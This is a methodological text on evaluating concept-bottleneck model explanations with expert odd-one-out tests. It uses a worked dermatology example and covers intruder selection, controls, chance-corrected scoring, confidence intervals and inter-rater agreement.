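Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied experts who could see the scores. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. They saw the model's suggested diagnosis and a slider for each concept, set to the model's score, and could move the sliders to see whether the suggestion changed. When they left the sliders alone, they agreed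 with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they moved at least one slider, they agreed with its original suggestion 65.6% of the time.

Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people who don't adjust the concepts trust the model too much. The evidence for that is weak, because a dermatologist who already agrees with a diagnosis has little reason to move the sliders. Participants who used the sliders were also about as accurate overall as those who never did (78.6% and 78.0%). Visible scores may still make experts too trusting, but a test with hidden scores can't show whether they do.

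### Revealing the scores after the first answer

A two-stage version recovers some of this information. The expert answers without the scores, the tester saves the answer and then shows the scores, and the expert keeps or changes the answer. Only the first answer counts as a test of the explanation, because the expert can identify the intruder from the scores.

The second answer shows how the expert reacts to the scores, but a change of mind is hard to interpret. Suppose the dermatologist first picks atypical pigment network, then sees 0.62 beside it and 0.04 beside milia-like cysts, and switches to the cysts. She may have looked again and found a faint network, or she may have deferred to the model. To find out, the tester can ask her to mark the network on the photograph. The tester can also show false scores on a few questions and explain this afterwards. If experts switch towards the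 false scores as often as towards the real ones, they are probably deferring.

When the scores are revealed also matters. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 crowdworkers predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, in 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 alone again. In the middle round, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the system's. Their average confidence still moved towards the system's average of about 80%, and in the last round it remained closer to that figure than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. There was no comparison group that worked without the system, so their confidence might have shifted anyway. Even so, scores revealed after one question could plausibly affect how an expert approaches the next, and a tester can avoid this by collecting the first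 answers to all questions before revealing any scores.

The drawback is that experts have to return to images they have already finished with. In *Who Goes First?*, the radiologists who began with a provisional assessment rated the AI system as less useful, and the paper suggests that interruptions and switching between tasks may explain their dissatisfaction.

### The expert's own certainty

Testers often ask experts how sure they are of their answers. This certainty is separate from the concept score. The 0.62 for atypical pigment network is the model's output for the photograph, while "fairly sure" describes the dermatologist's confidence in her own answer, so averaging the two would produce a number with no clear meaning. She should also state her certainty before she sees any scores, because of the drift Li and colleagues found.

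Giving confident answers more weight in a test of explanations would help only if confident experts are right more often, and they may not be. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports 384 expert ratings in which confidence averaged 3.58 out of 5 when the expert was correct and 3.46 when not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Saralajew and colleagues did use certainty weights when they trained models on the per-image bird labels. Crowdworkers had rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and labels with the lowest certainty counted a tenth as much as those with the highest. Dermatologists may know their own limits better when they look at skin lesions, but a tester would need evidence of that before using such weights. Until then, it makes sense to count all answers equally and use certainty to decide what to check first.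 If several dermatologists confidently pick irregular streaks, the model's streak detection is a good place to start.

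## Choosing the irrelevant concept

The difficulty of an odd-one-out question depends largely on the intruder. In the skin-lesion example, a dermatologist can fairly easily pick out milia-like cysts from three signs of melanoma. If the tester replaces the cysts with "irregular dots", another sign of melanoma that the model gave a middling score, the same dermatologist may hesitate over the same photograph. The share of correct answers will probably fall, even though the model and its listed concepts haven't changed.

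Scores from two studies are comparable only if the testers chose the irrelevant concepts in the same way. A model that scores 90% when the irrelevant concepts are far-fetched may be worse than one that scores 70% when they are similar to the relevant ones.

### Four places to take an intruder from

Suppose the model in the example also scored several concepts that it did not list. The tester could take the intruder from any of four places (the scores are invented, as before):

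| Where the intruder comes from | Intruder for this lesion | Concept score | What a correct answer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw from the unlisted concepts | Branching red vessels | 0.21 | The listed concepts fit better than an arbitrary one |
| The bottom of the ranking | Red lacunae (round red pools, typical of a harmless haemangioma) | 0.01 | The top and bottom of the ranking are the right way round |
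| A similar class | Milia-like cysts | 0.04 | The explanation fits melanoma better than seborrhoeic keratosis |
| Just below the listed concepts | Irregular dots | 0.35 | The ranking holds even where scores are close |

Drawing the irrelevant concept at random is easy for other researchers to repeat and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. But the difficulty varies between questions, so only the average over many questions means much. The difficulty also depends on the list of concepts. If the list covers everyday objects as well as skin, the draw may produce "wooden handle", which takes no medical knowledge to reject.

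Using the lowest-scoring concept as the irrelevant one makes the weakest test, because even a crude model can tell a dark, irregular lesion from a cluster of red lacunae. The same rare concept may also score lowest for most photographs. After ten questions with red lacunae as the answer, experts will stop looking at the lesions.

An intruder concept from a similar class tests a distinction that dermatologists care about, since seborrhoeic keratosis can look like melanoma. If they look at the photograph and pick the cysts as the intruder, the explanation contains features that separate the two diagnoses. However, they can also pick the cysts without looking at the photograph.

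The near miss is the strictest of the four and the hardest to interpret. A score of 0.35 may be reasonable for a lesion with a few faint dots. In that case, a dermatologist who sees the dots and picks another concept has not found a fault in the three listed concepts, so near misses test the order of the ranking more than whether the list is correct.

A tester can use more than one kind of intruder with the same photographs and the same listed concepts, and report a separate score for each kind. Any difference between the scores then comes from the intruders.

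### How much difference the wrong option makes

Language tests give an idea of the size of the effect. Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, studied cloze questions, in which the reader picks a word for a gap in a passage. Six language models, trained to answer such questions, scored candidate words by how likely each was to be chosen as the answer. The researchers took hard wrong options from the top third and easy ones from the bottom third, then trained a further model to write both kinds. Five learners of English and ten proficient speakers each answered 50 questions with four options:

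| Option | Chosen by learners | Chosen by proficient speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Hard wrong option | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Wrong option from the original exam | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Easy wrong option | 0.2% | 0.4% |

An odd-one-out question reverses the roles. The intruder is the right answer, and it is hard to find when it seems to fit the image. In both formats, the difficulty comes from an option that nearly fits. Almost nobody chose the words that were easy to rule out, so a four-option question with one easy wrong option effectively has three.

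Some of the hard words were also good answers. Proficient speakers judged 8.4% of the hard words invalid as wrong options, compared with 1.0% of the easy ones. In one passage the narrator thinks about looking after a collection of picture books and magazines, and the missing word is "different". The model's hard words for this gap include "various", which means almost the same, and "old" and "interesting", which fit just as well. Making the options harder therefore made the answer key less reliable. This may be why the proficient speakers chose the intended answer less often than the learners, but the groups are too small to tell.

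*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar tendency in medicine to choose wrong options that are close to the right answer. Its benchmark shows AI models several microscope images of one diseased tissue and asks them to choose the diagnosis from ten options. In 178 of the cases from a hospital's teaching library, the wrong options included a disease that doctors classically confuse with the right one. When the 28 open models got these cases wrong, they chose such a disease 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.7% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. For the four proprietary models, the figure was between 33.2% and 45.1%. Accuracy was also lower when five or more wrong options came from the same disease family as the right answer (25%) than when none did (34%). Diseases from large families may be harder to diagnose anyway, so the options may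 not explain the whole difference.

### What makes an intruder valid

An intruder must be visibly absent from the image to the expert. It can't be another name for a listed concept, a broader or narrower version of one, or something that usually appears alongside one. It should also be about as long and as specific as the other options.

CaseScope has a rule set that a tester can adapt. Zhang and colleagues mapped every diagnosis to an ontology, a structured list that records its synonyms, disease family and organ system. The program that writes the questions first takes known look-alikes, then diseases from the same family, and then widens the search step by step. It skips any disease that would make the question unfair:

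| What the rules exclude | Example in pathology | Counterpart for a skin lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Haemangiopericytoma, an outdated name for solitary fibrous tumour | "Blue-white haze" beside "blue-whitish veil" |
| Parents and subtypes | Breast carcinoma beside invasive ductal carcinoma | "Pigment network" beside "atypical pigment network" |
| The same disease at another site | Squamous cell carcinoma of the cervix and of the skin | "Streaks at the upper edge" beside "irregular streaks" |
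| Diseases that the standard stain can't separate | Some kidney cancers that need a further test | "Firm to the touch", which no photograph can show |
| Grades of one disease (a separate task covers these) | Low and high grades of the same breast tumour | "Typical pigment network" beside "atypical pigment network" |

The last counterpart fails because the two networks contradict each other, so an expert knows that one of them must be the intruder and has a 50% chance of guessing which.

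The intruder should not be a concept that often appears together with one on the list, even if the model scored it low. Diagnoses don't need this rule because each case in CaseScope has only one right diagnosis, whereas a lesion can have many concepts at once. For example, milia-like cysts often appear together with comedo-like openings, dark plugs that are also typical of seborrhoeic keratosis, so the openings are a risky intruder when the cysts are on the list.

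Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the wording revealed the answers. In one task, models judge four statements about a case, two true and two false. Always calling the two shortest statements true gives 50% accuracy, and a similar rule based on negated statements gives 51%, both about chance. An odd-one-out test can be checked the same way. With four options, the intruder should be the longest about a quarter of the time, and the shortest equally often.

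Specificity is harder to check by counting. Almost any mole is "dark", but very few have a "white scar-like area in the lower left", so the more detailed option is the safer guess for the irrelevant concept. Some generated concepts are vague enough to apply to anything. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write concepts for a bottleneck model, and one of the top three for "airplane" was "amazing".

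### When the model's own score is the only evidence

If nobody has labelled the concepts, the tester usually has only the model's low score as evidence that the intruder is absent, and the test is supposed to examine whether those scores are accurate. If the intruder is milia-like cysts and the model has missed cysts that are there, every concept shown to the dermatologist is present and they have to guess. A wrong guess counts against the listed concepts, which are correct. The model then seems to have detected a concept that is absent, when its mistake was missing the cysts.

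The mixed-list test from the previous section, in which crowdworkers ticked 7.4% of the random concepts, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. *TIBET* (2023), a paper on bias in image generators, reports that the model named its concepts from 48 pictures, of which the workers saw only ten. Some of their ticks were surely careless. But if 7.4% of intruders really were present and experts guessed on those questions, a model with a flawless list would score only about 94% on a four-option test.

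*TIBET* counts these ticks as concepts the model missed and estimates the model's error at about 18%. That figure depends heavily on the number of random concepts on the list. If there were twenty instead of five, and workers ticked concepts at the same rates, the figure would rise to about 45%. Using five random concepts can show that a model misses some concepts, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many.

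Near misses are riskier choices than random concepts because they may actually be present. In the audit described earlier, most of the high-scoring concepts that a training procedure had counted as absent were present.

The remedy is to have a second expert check the intruder before anyone answers the question. This expert sees the photograph and the name of the concept, but not the score, and marks the concept as present, absent or impossible to tell. Mixing in some of the listed concepts helps keep the expert from guessing that every name is meant to be absent. For 200 photographs and a model with 50 concepts, full labelling takes 10,000 judgements, while checking one intruder per photograph takes 200, plus those for the concepts mixed in.

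The tester should keep only the questions where the intruder is clearly absent. An intruder that turns out to be present is a concept the model missed, and dropping the question removes that miss from the score. The tester should therefore report the number of dropped questions, such as 20 of 200, alongside the percentage of correct answers.

Software can reduce the checking but probably can't replace it. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent check all 436 teaching cases and their multiple-choice questions. It flagged 64 cases and 7 questions, and a pathologist re-examined only those, so any labelling error the agent missed remains. Kang and colleagues used a language model to remove candidate words that fitted the gap, about 21% of the total, and then sorted the rest into easy and hard, but some of the hard words in their human tests were still valid answers.

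### Answering without looking at the image

A valid intruder can still be too easy to find. Like the black bird in the sample question from De Santis and colleagues, the milia-like cysts stand out in two ways, one of which doesn't involve the photograph. Even with the diagnosis hidden, a dermatologist could pick them out just by knowing which signs go together.

CaseScope shows that models can beat chance with this kind of knowledge alone. In its true-or-false task, the true statements are textbook criteria of the disease and the false ones are features of other diseases, mostly ones that look similar. Zhang and colleagues found that the four proprietary models judged 83.2% to 93.2% of the statements correctly with the images and 63.7% to 83.0% without them. Guessing would give 50%. One of them, GPT-5.6-luna, got 87.1% with the images and 71.7% without, so more than half of its lead over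 chance came from the text.

The text said where in the body the tissue came from, and the two true statements described the same disease. Both clues could help a guesser with medical knowledge pick out the irrelevant statement. The guessers here were AI models, but pathologists know the same textbook material and could use the same clues.

Small hints beside the image also affect performance. When the researchers removed the one line naming the body part from the ten-option questions, 25 of the 28 open models did worse, by up to 9.4 percentage points. In an odd-one-out test, a caption with the patient's age or the position of the lesion could help experts in the same way.

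The tester can close much of this gap by choosing an intruder that scored low but belongs to the same diagnosis as the listed concepts. White scar-like areas, for example, are a sign of melanoma, and the model might have scored them at 0.06 for this lesion. All four options would then point to melanoma, so the dermatologist would have to look at the photograph to see which one is missing. However, such a concept is more likely than one from an unrelated disease to be present despite its low score, so the second expert's check matters more.

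### Controls

Even with carefully chosen intruders, a tester needs to know how much of the score depends on the image. The simplest control is to give the same options to other experts without the image. Suppose experts find the intruder 82% of the time with the image. If the group without it succeeds 30% of the time, most of the score depends on the image. If that group succeeds 78% of the time, the 82% is almost no evidence for or against the explanation. The tester can also use the control to improve the test by replacing every intruder that most people find without the image.

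In another control, the tester keeps the photograph and the intruder but takes the listed concepts from another lesion's explanation. Experts who look at the photograph should then find several concepts that don't belong, so their answers should spread out. If they pick the original intruder as often as before, the model's list suited this lesion no better than the borrowed one. The borrowed list should come from a lesion with the same diagnosis. Using a list from another melanoma, for example, can reveal that the model lists the usual signs of melanoma for every melanoma. A list from a harmless mole would not reveal this, because even those generic signs would fit a melanoma better.

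The tester also needs an estimate of the highest score to expect, because experts disagree and photographs are sometimes unclear. To get one, an expert looks at each lesion and writes a question with three concepts that are present and one that is absent, all from the model's list. Other experts answer these along with the model's questions, without knowing which are which. If they find the intruder in 90% of the expert's questions and 82% of the model's, the model is close to what a human author achieves. The expert has to choose intruders by the same rule used for the model's questions, or the two scores aren't comparable, for the reason given at the start of this section.

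Catch items are meant to detect people who click at random, which none of these controls does. Yang and colleagues included them when crowdworkers judged their generated concepts. Each worker saw a phrase and twelve images and selected the ones it described. Ten were chosen to match the class or the concept, and the other two were catch items drawn at random from other classes. The researchers discarded any answer that selected a catch item, unless all the workers who judged that phrase had done so. This removed 18% of the answers.

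Some of those workers may have been right. For the skin images, the colour "dark brown or black" was a top concept for both melanoma and ordinary moles. A worker judging that concept for melanoma who sees a dark mole among the controls should select it, but the answer would be discarded unless the other workers agreed. Random control images have the same weakness as random intruders, because nobody has checked that they lack the concept.

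In a test with experts, a catch question should therefore have an intruder that can't be present, such as "striped breast" for a skin lesion. A few such questions are enough, and the tester should leave them out of the final score, since spotting a bird's feature among skin features doesn't test the model. The tester should also decide beforehand how many misses disqualify someone. With 477 annotators, Yang and colleagues could lose nearly a fifth of the answers and still have enough, but a study with ten dermatologists couldn't.

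## Scoring the answers

The simplest score for an odd-one-out test is the share of answers that name the intruder. Chang and colleagues called this model precision and calculated it for each question separately. If $m$ experts answer question $d$, the intruder is $c^*_d$ and expert $i$ picks $c_{d,i}$, it is

$$\mathrm{MP}_d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(c_{d,i} = c^*_d)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the expert picked the intruder and 0 if not. The average over all questions is the score for the model. Chang and colleagues used it for word intrusion, and Bhatia and colleagues later applied it to topic intrusion.

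Suppose five dermatologists answer the same 20 questions about the skin-lesion model, with four options each, and name the intruder in 62 of their 100 answers. Precision is 0.62, but guessing alone would give 0.25. To correct for this, assume that the experts know the answer to a share $c$ of the questions and guess on the rest. With $k$ options, precision is then $p = c + (1-c)/k$, and solving for $c$ gives the chance-corrected score

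$$c = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The chance-corrected score here is (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.49. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The score is negative when experts pick the intruder less often than chance because a listed concept looks more out of place.

In some tests, the number of options varies between questions. Shi and Weninger (2018), in *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks*, asked crowdworkers to find the intruder among up to eight document titles, with fewer titles when the group was small. Testers should then correct each question's score for guessing, using that question's own number of options, $k$, before averaging.

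Answers such as "none" and "cannot tell" also complicate the score. If experts pick the intruder in 62 of the 100 answers, a listed concept in 25, "none" in 8 and "cannot tell" in 5, precision is 62% over all answers, 65% without the "cannot tell" answers and 71% over the answers that picked a concept. The tester should choose one of these three measures before the study starts. The correction for guessing fits only the third, because experts who can decline to choose don't have to guess.

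### How precise the score is

With only 100 answers, 62% could easily have been 55% or 68%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 62 out of 100 it runs from about 0.52 to 0.71.

The more familiar formula, $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives intervals that are too narrow for very high scores. In the philosophy of science study by Prouteau and colleagues, five students found every intruder for the ten topics of the smallest BERTopic model, giving 50 correct answers out of 50. The familiar formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

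Even that interval is too optimistic, because the formula is valid only for independent answers. Experts who answer the same question see the same photograph and concepts, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If the five students always answered alike, the study would have only ten independent answers, and the interval would start at 72%.

Most studies fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the correlation $\rho$ between two dermatologists' results on the same question is 0.4. Both are then right on about 48% of questions, compared with 38% if their answers were independent. The effective sample size is

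$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{1 + 4 \times 0.4} \approx 38$$

and the interval widens to about 0.46 to 0.76. After correction for guessing, that is 0.28 to 0.67. A tester who doesn't want to estimate the correlation can draw 20 questions at random with replacement, keep all five answers to each, recalculate the score and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives a similar interval.

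Adding questions helps much more than adding experts. Going from five to ten dermatologists with the same 20 questions raises the effective sample only from 38 to 43, and no number of dermatologists would bring it above 50. Keeping five dermatologists and doubling the questions to 40 raises it to 77. But the interval describes how these five would do on more questions of the same kind. If one of them is careless or trained in a different tradition, more questions won't fix that, so each expert's score should also appear separately.

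Hoyle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of the size they expected between topic models. By that standard, the eight in Chang and colleagues' study were too few. Most testers can't recruit fifteen dermatologists, so a comparison between two skin-lesion models will usually need many photographs and a large difference between the models.

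### Grading wrong answers with the hidden scores

Precision treats all wrong answers alike. But a dermatologist who rejects the model's third-ranked concept disagrees with it less than one who rejects its top concept. Topic log odds, which Chang and colleagues introduced for topic intrusion, uses the hidden scores to measure the difference. If $s_d(c)$ is the score of concept $c$ for photograph $d$, it is

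$$\mathrm{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl[\log s_d(c^*_d) - \log s_d(c_{d,i})\bigr]$$

The best possible value is 0, when everyone picks the intruder. For the skin lesion from the earlier example, each choice contributes:

| Concept picked | Concept score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Milia-like cysts (the intruder) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.62 | log(0.04/0.62) = −2.74 |
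| Irregular streaks | 0.74 | log(0.04/0.74) = −2.92 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.81 | log(0.04/0.81) = −3.01 |

If three dermatologists pick the cysts, one the network and one the streaks, the average score is −1.13. The three wrong answers carry almost the same penalty because the intruder's tiny score dominates every ratio. If irregular dots (0.35) were the intruder, the penalty for picking the network would be only 0.57. The choice of intruder therefore affects the penalty as well as the difficulty.

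The measure is misleading when scores are badly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the concepts that score 0.8 are present. Log odds use the scores as they are, so a drop from 0.04 to 0.004 counts as much as a drop from 0.4 to 0.04. Squaring every concept score would leave the ranking, the questions and the experts' answers unchanged but double the log odds.

A model can even get a nearly perfect result by giving every concept almost the same score. If the four options scored 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48, experts who guessed at random would average −0.05. That looks far better than the −1.13 above, where three of five dermatologists agreed with the model.

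Log odds and precision, the rate at which workers find the intruder, can favor different models, as Bhatia and colleagues found with their word-cluster model. It had the best log odds of their five topic models, −0.12 on the news and −0.10 on the mixed corpus, although workers found its intruder less than half the time. Latent Dirichlet allocation scored −0.78 and −1.84. When other workers rated the top topic for each document from 0 to 3, the cluster model averaged 0.41 and 0.66, compared with 1.26 and 1.01 for latent Dirichlet allocation. These ratings agreed with precision, which Bhatia and colleagues consider more robust than log odds.

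Concept scores also pose a practical problem because the logarithm is undefined for zero and negative numbers, and the dot products used as scores in CLIP-based models can be negative.

It is safer to grade wrong answers using only the order of the scores. In the example with 62 correct answers, the 38 wrong answers each named a listed concept. If those choices had nothing to do with the scores, about 13 would fall on each of the three ranks. If 22 fall on the third-ranked concept, 10 on the second and 6 on the first, experts tend to doubt the concepts that the model scored lower. Badly calibrated scores would give the same result if their order were the same.

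### How many of the listed concepts are wrong

A precision of 62% can correspond to different shares of correct listed concepts, depending on what experts do when several options don't belong.

Suppose each listed concept has an independent chance $q$ of being absent from the photograph, the intruder is always absent, and the expert recognises every concept perfectly. If all the listed concepts are present, the expert picks the intruder. If $j$ of them are absent, there are $j + 1$ right answers from the expert's point of view, and a random choice among them lands on the intruder with probability $1/(j+1)$. For four options and $q = 0.2$:

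| Absent listed concepts | Share of questions | Chance of picking the intruder | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 1/2 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 1/3 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 1/4 | 0.002 |

The total is 0.74. In general, the number of absent listed concepts follows a binomial distribution, so accuracy is

$$A = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{j+1}\binom{k-1}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-1-j} = \frac{1 - (1-q)^k}{kq}$$

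The identity $\frac{1}{j+1}\binom{k-1}{j} = \frac{1}{k}\binom{k}{j+1}$ turns the sum into a binomial sum with one term missing. With four options, accuracy is 0.54 at $q = 0.4$ and falls to 0.25 when every listed concept is wrong.

An accuracy of 62% implies that about 31% of the listed concepts are wrong. The accuracy interval of 46% to 76% corresponds to between 18% and 51% of concepts being wrong, so a study of this size can't show whether a list is fairly good or half wrong.

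The formula also shows how often experts can answer correctly when the list is partly wrong. At $q = 0.31$, the whole list is right for only about 32 of every 100 questions. The other 30 correct answers come from questions where at least one listed concept is absent and the expert happened to pick the intruder rather than an absent concept.

The score also depends on the number of options. A model with the same 31% error rate would score only 38% on questions with eight options. The scores still differ after correcting for guessing, at 0.49 and 0.29, so studies with different numbers of options are hard to compare.

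All of this depends on assumptions that may fail. The table shows what an accuracy of 62% would imply if one of them failed and the others held:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Implied share of wrong listed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All hold | – | 0.31 |
| Errors are independent | On some photographs all three listed concepts are wrong, on the rest none | 0.51 |
| Errors are independent | No photograph has more than one wrong listed concept | 0.25 |
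| The intruder is absent | It is present in one question out of ten | 0.26 |
| The expert is perfect | The expert guesses on 13% of questions | 0.26 |
| The expert picks at random among absent concepts | The intruder is twice as likely to be picked as any other absent concept | 0.49 |

Errors probably cluster. A blurred photograph or a misread diagnosis can affect every concept at once, so the damage is concentrated in a few badly affected questions. The correction for guessing also divides questions into those with a clear answer and those that can only be answered by guessing, which is why the value of 0.51 is one minus the chance-corrected score.

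A tester can measure some of the other failures. A second expert's check shows how often intruders are present, and the expert-written questions show how often dermatologists make mistakes even when the list is right. If dermatologists find the intruder in 90% of the expert-written questions, they behave as if they guessed on 13% of them, the figure in the table.

The last failure is the most serious because it can give a bad model a high score. A dermatologist who sees no network and no red lacunae will probably reject the lacunae, which look nothing like the lesion. If experts always choose the most obviously absent concept and that is always the intruder, accuracy is 100% no matter how many of the listed concepts are wrong. The formula is therefore useful only when the intruder is about as plausible as the model's typical mistakes.

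### Why an answer was wrong

Suppose a dermatologist picks atypical pigment network instead of the cysts. The model may have listed a network that isn't there, but there are at least three other explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up question:

| Cause | Follow-up question | Answer that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| False listed concept | Is an atypical pigment network visible? If so, mark it. | No, and a second expert agrees |
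| Intruder present | Are milia-like cysts visible? If so, mark them. | Yes, and a second expert finds them in the same place |
| Expert error | Please look at the photograph again. Is there a network? | Yes, I overlooked it |
| Unclear wording | What would you expect to see if this concept were present? | Experts describe different things |

More than one cause can apply at once. If the network is absent and the cysts are present, the dermatologist's choice was right and the model made two mistakes.

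Unclear wording is easy to mistake for a false concept. Two dermatologists may see the same brown mesh but disagree about whether its lines vary enough in width to be "atypical". Asking them whether the concept is present only repeats the disagreement, but asking what they look for can show where their definitions differ. The fix is then to define the concept more clearly rather than to change the model.

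The tester should save follow-up questions until the expert has finished the whole test, and should include questions about some correct answers. If the tester asked only about wrong answers, experts would know that they had disagreed with the model and might change their minds. Correct answers also need checking because many of them can fail to reveal that a listed concept is false. For those, the tester can ask whether any other option fails to match the photograph.

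The pattern of answers to a question gives a first indication of the cause. If all five dermatologists reject the network, one of the listed concepts is probably false. If only one does, an oversight is more likely. Answers spread over all four options suggest that nothing stands out, perhaps because the intruder is present in the photograph or the photograph is poor.

In studies of text, workers' lack of knowledge can easily look like a fault in the model. Shi and Weninger tested methods that arrange documents from general to specific. They included five easy questions and discarded the judgements of every worker who got fewer than 80% of them right, which left 13,165 of 31,494 judgements. Scores were still fairly low for titles of computer science papers. Shi and Weninger attributed this to workers who were "probably not computer scientists", but they did not measure the workers' knowledge.

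Hoyle and colleagues asked their workers whether they knew the words. The workers said they did more than 90% of the time for two of the topic models, but only 70% of the time for the third, a neural model that tended to produce specialised topics. When the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words, that model's word-intrusion score rose substantially.

An odd-one-out test can include a question about whether experts recognise a concept's name. Removing the answers of those who don't can hide a weakness in the explanation, which may be of little use to dermatologists who don't recognise the name, even if it is correct. Reporting the score both with and without those answers is more informative than reporting only one.

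Raters can know every word and still miss the intruder. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". These words make sense together to someone who knows that the New York Times prints property listings. Similarly, a dermatologist may know every term in an explanation but not the convention behind it, for example that the model's developers used "streaks" only for lines at the edge of a lesion.

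### Agreement between experts

Precision measures how often experts' answers match the model's, and agreement measures how often they match each other. Agreement can be high even when precision is low. In Chang and colleagues' study, seven of eight workers chose "taxis", which was not the model's intruder, so precision for that topic was at most 12.5% despite near-perfect agreement.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

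$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of pairs of answers that match, and $P_e$ is the share expected to match by chance, about 0.25 when the four options are in random order. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Light's kappa averages Cohen's kappa over every pair in a larger group, and Fleiss' kappa handles the whole group in one calculation.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Topic Taxonomy Discovery in the Box Embedding Space*, used Light's kappa in a topic-intrusion test comparing three models that sort topics into levels, from general to specific. Ten graduate students in computer science read New York Times articles and looked for the intruder among four topics, each shown as ten keywords. Kappa was 0.607, which they describe as fairly high agreement. With four options, this means that two students chose the same topic about 71%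 of the time.

That figure alone doesn't show whether the students agreed with the models. It could arise if every student found the intruder 83% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong topic at random, or if students found it less often but tended to choose the same wrong topic.

Kappa adds little when accuracy is very high. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes three example-intruder tests of topics found in text, mainly people's conversations with AI companions. Annotators saw five summaries from one topic and one from another. They found the intruder 93.3%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.94. If annotators made independent errors and spread them evenly across the other options, those accuracies alone would produce kappas of about 0.85, 0.92 and 0.94. The high agreement therefore comes almost entirely from the high accuracy and is not further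 evidence for the topics.

Kappa is more useful for a middling score such as 62%. If the dermatologists' errors are independent and scattered, kappa will be about 0.24, and the first things to check are the photographs, the wording and the intruders. If the dermatologists nearly always agree, with all five naming the intruder for about twelve photographs and all five rejecting the same listed concept for each of the other eight, accuracy will be about the same but kappa will be close to 1. The tester then has eight specific concepts to investigate.

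### Majority votes and the CLUE experiment

Some studies combine the answers to each question into a majority vote. This makes the score less sensitive to individual slips. Each question also counts only once, so the tester doesn't have to correct the sample size for correlated answers. But a majority vote usually gives a higher score than individual answers, so the two scores aren't comparable.

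*CLUE*, the paper whose test offered only two concepts, illustrates this. Its method measures how uncertain a language model is about each concept in its answers. The language model answers the same question several times, five in the experiments, and a program extracts concepts from the answers. Another model then estimates the probability $s_{ij}$ that answer $i$ implies concept $j$. The uncertainty of the concept is

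$$U(c_j) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. In an example about who founded Apple, every answer named the three founders, and that concept had an uncertainty of 0.004. The fact that one of them, Ronald Wayne, sold his stake appeared in only one answer and had an uncertainty of 7.965. The sale really happened, so high uncertainty doesn't mean that a concept is false.

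With pairs of concepts, the majority of the five workers agreed with the uncertainty values 91% of the time. Workers also compared two complete answers, one with high and one with low uncertainty according to SelfCheckGPT, which scores whole sentences. The majority preferred the less uncertain answer only 58% of the time. After correction for guessing between two options, the scores are 0.82 for concepts and 0.16 for complete answers. The Wilson interval for 58% runs from 48% to 67%, so the sentence method may have done no better than chance.

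The 91% overstates how often a single worker would agree with the uncertainty values. If the five workers judged independently and all the pairs were equally difficult, an individual agreement rate of about 76% would produce a majority rate of 91%. The task may also explain part of the difference between the methods, because two complete answers to the same question are often both relevant, while one of two isolated concepts may clearly be a side issue. Workers judged only relevance, so a false concept that appeared in all five answers could have low uncertainty and still win the vote.

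## Domain experts as judges and what their studies have found

The dermatologists in the last three sections are invented because studies with real ones are hard to find. There may be no published odd-one-out test of concepts with domain experts and hidden scores. Most of what is known about how experts judge concepts comes from studies in which they rated or ranked explanations.

Researchers have mostly given intruder questions about concepts to people without training in the subject. Sun and colleagues tested text concepts on 42 online workers, who passed a screening test and then looked for the passage that didn't belong among four. The experts in Fel and colleagues' study specialized in machine learning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, adds that they answered an announcement in the authors' laboratory or company. The students who judged topics from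 philosophy journals knew the subject, but they judged whether words belonged together, not whether a topic fitted an article.

*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) comes closer in one respect, because its software hid each sample's rank to avoid influencing the judges. Medical experts and laypeople answered yes-or-no questions about single images or pairs to find irrelevant pictures, near-duplicates and wrong labels in collections of skin images. Hiding the rank is the same precaution as hiding concept scores, but the study had no concepts to judge.

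### What expertise adds

An expert can recognise things that a layperson can't. *SkinCon* (2023) is a collection of skin images that dermatologists labelled with the standardised terms they use to describe examination findings. A papule, for example, is a small raised bump, and a plaque is a broader raised patch. A layperson can learn these definitions in a minute but will probably struggle to apply them to a blurred photograph taken from above.

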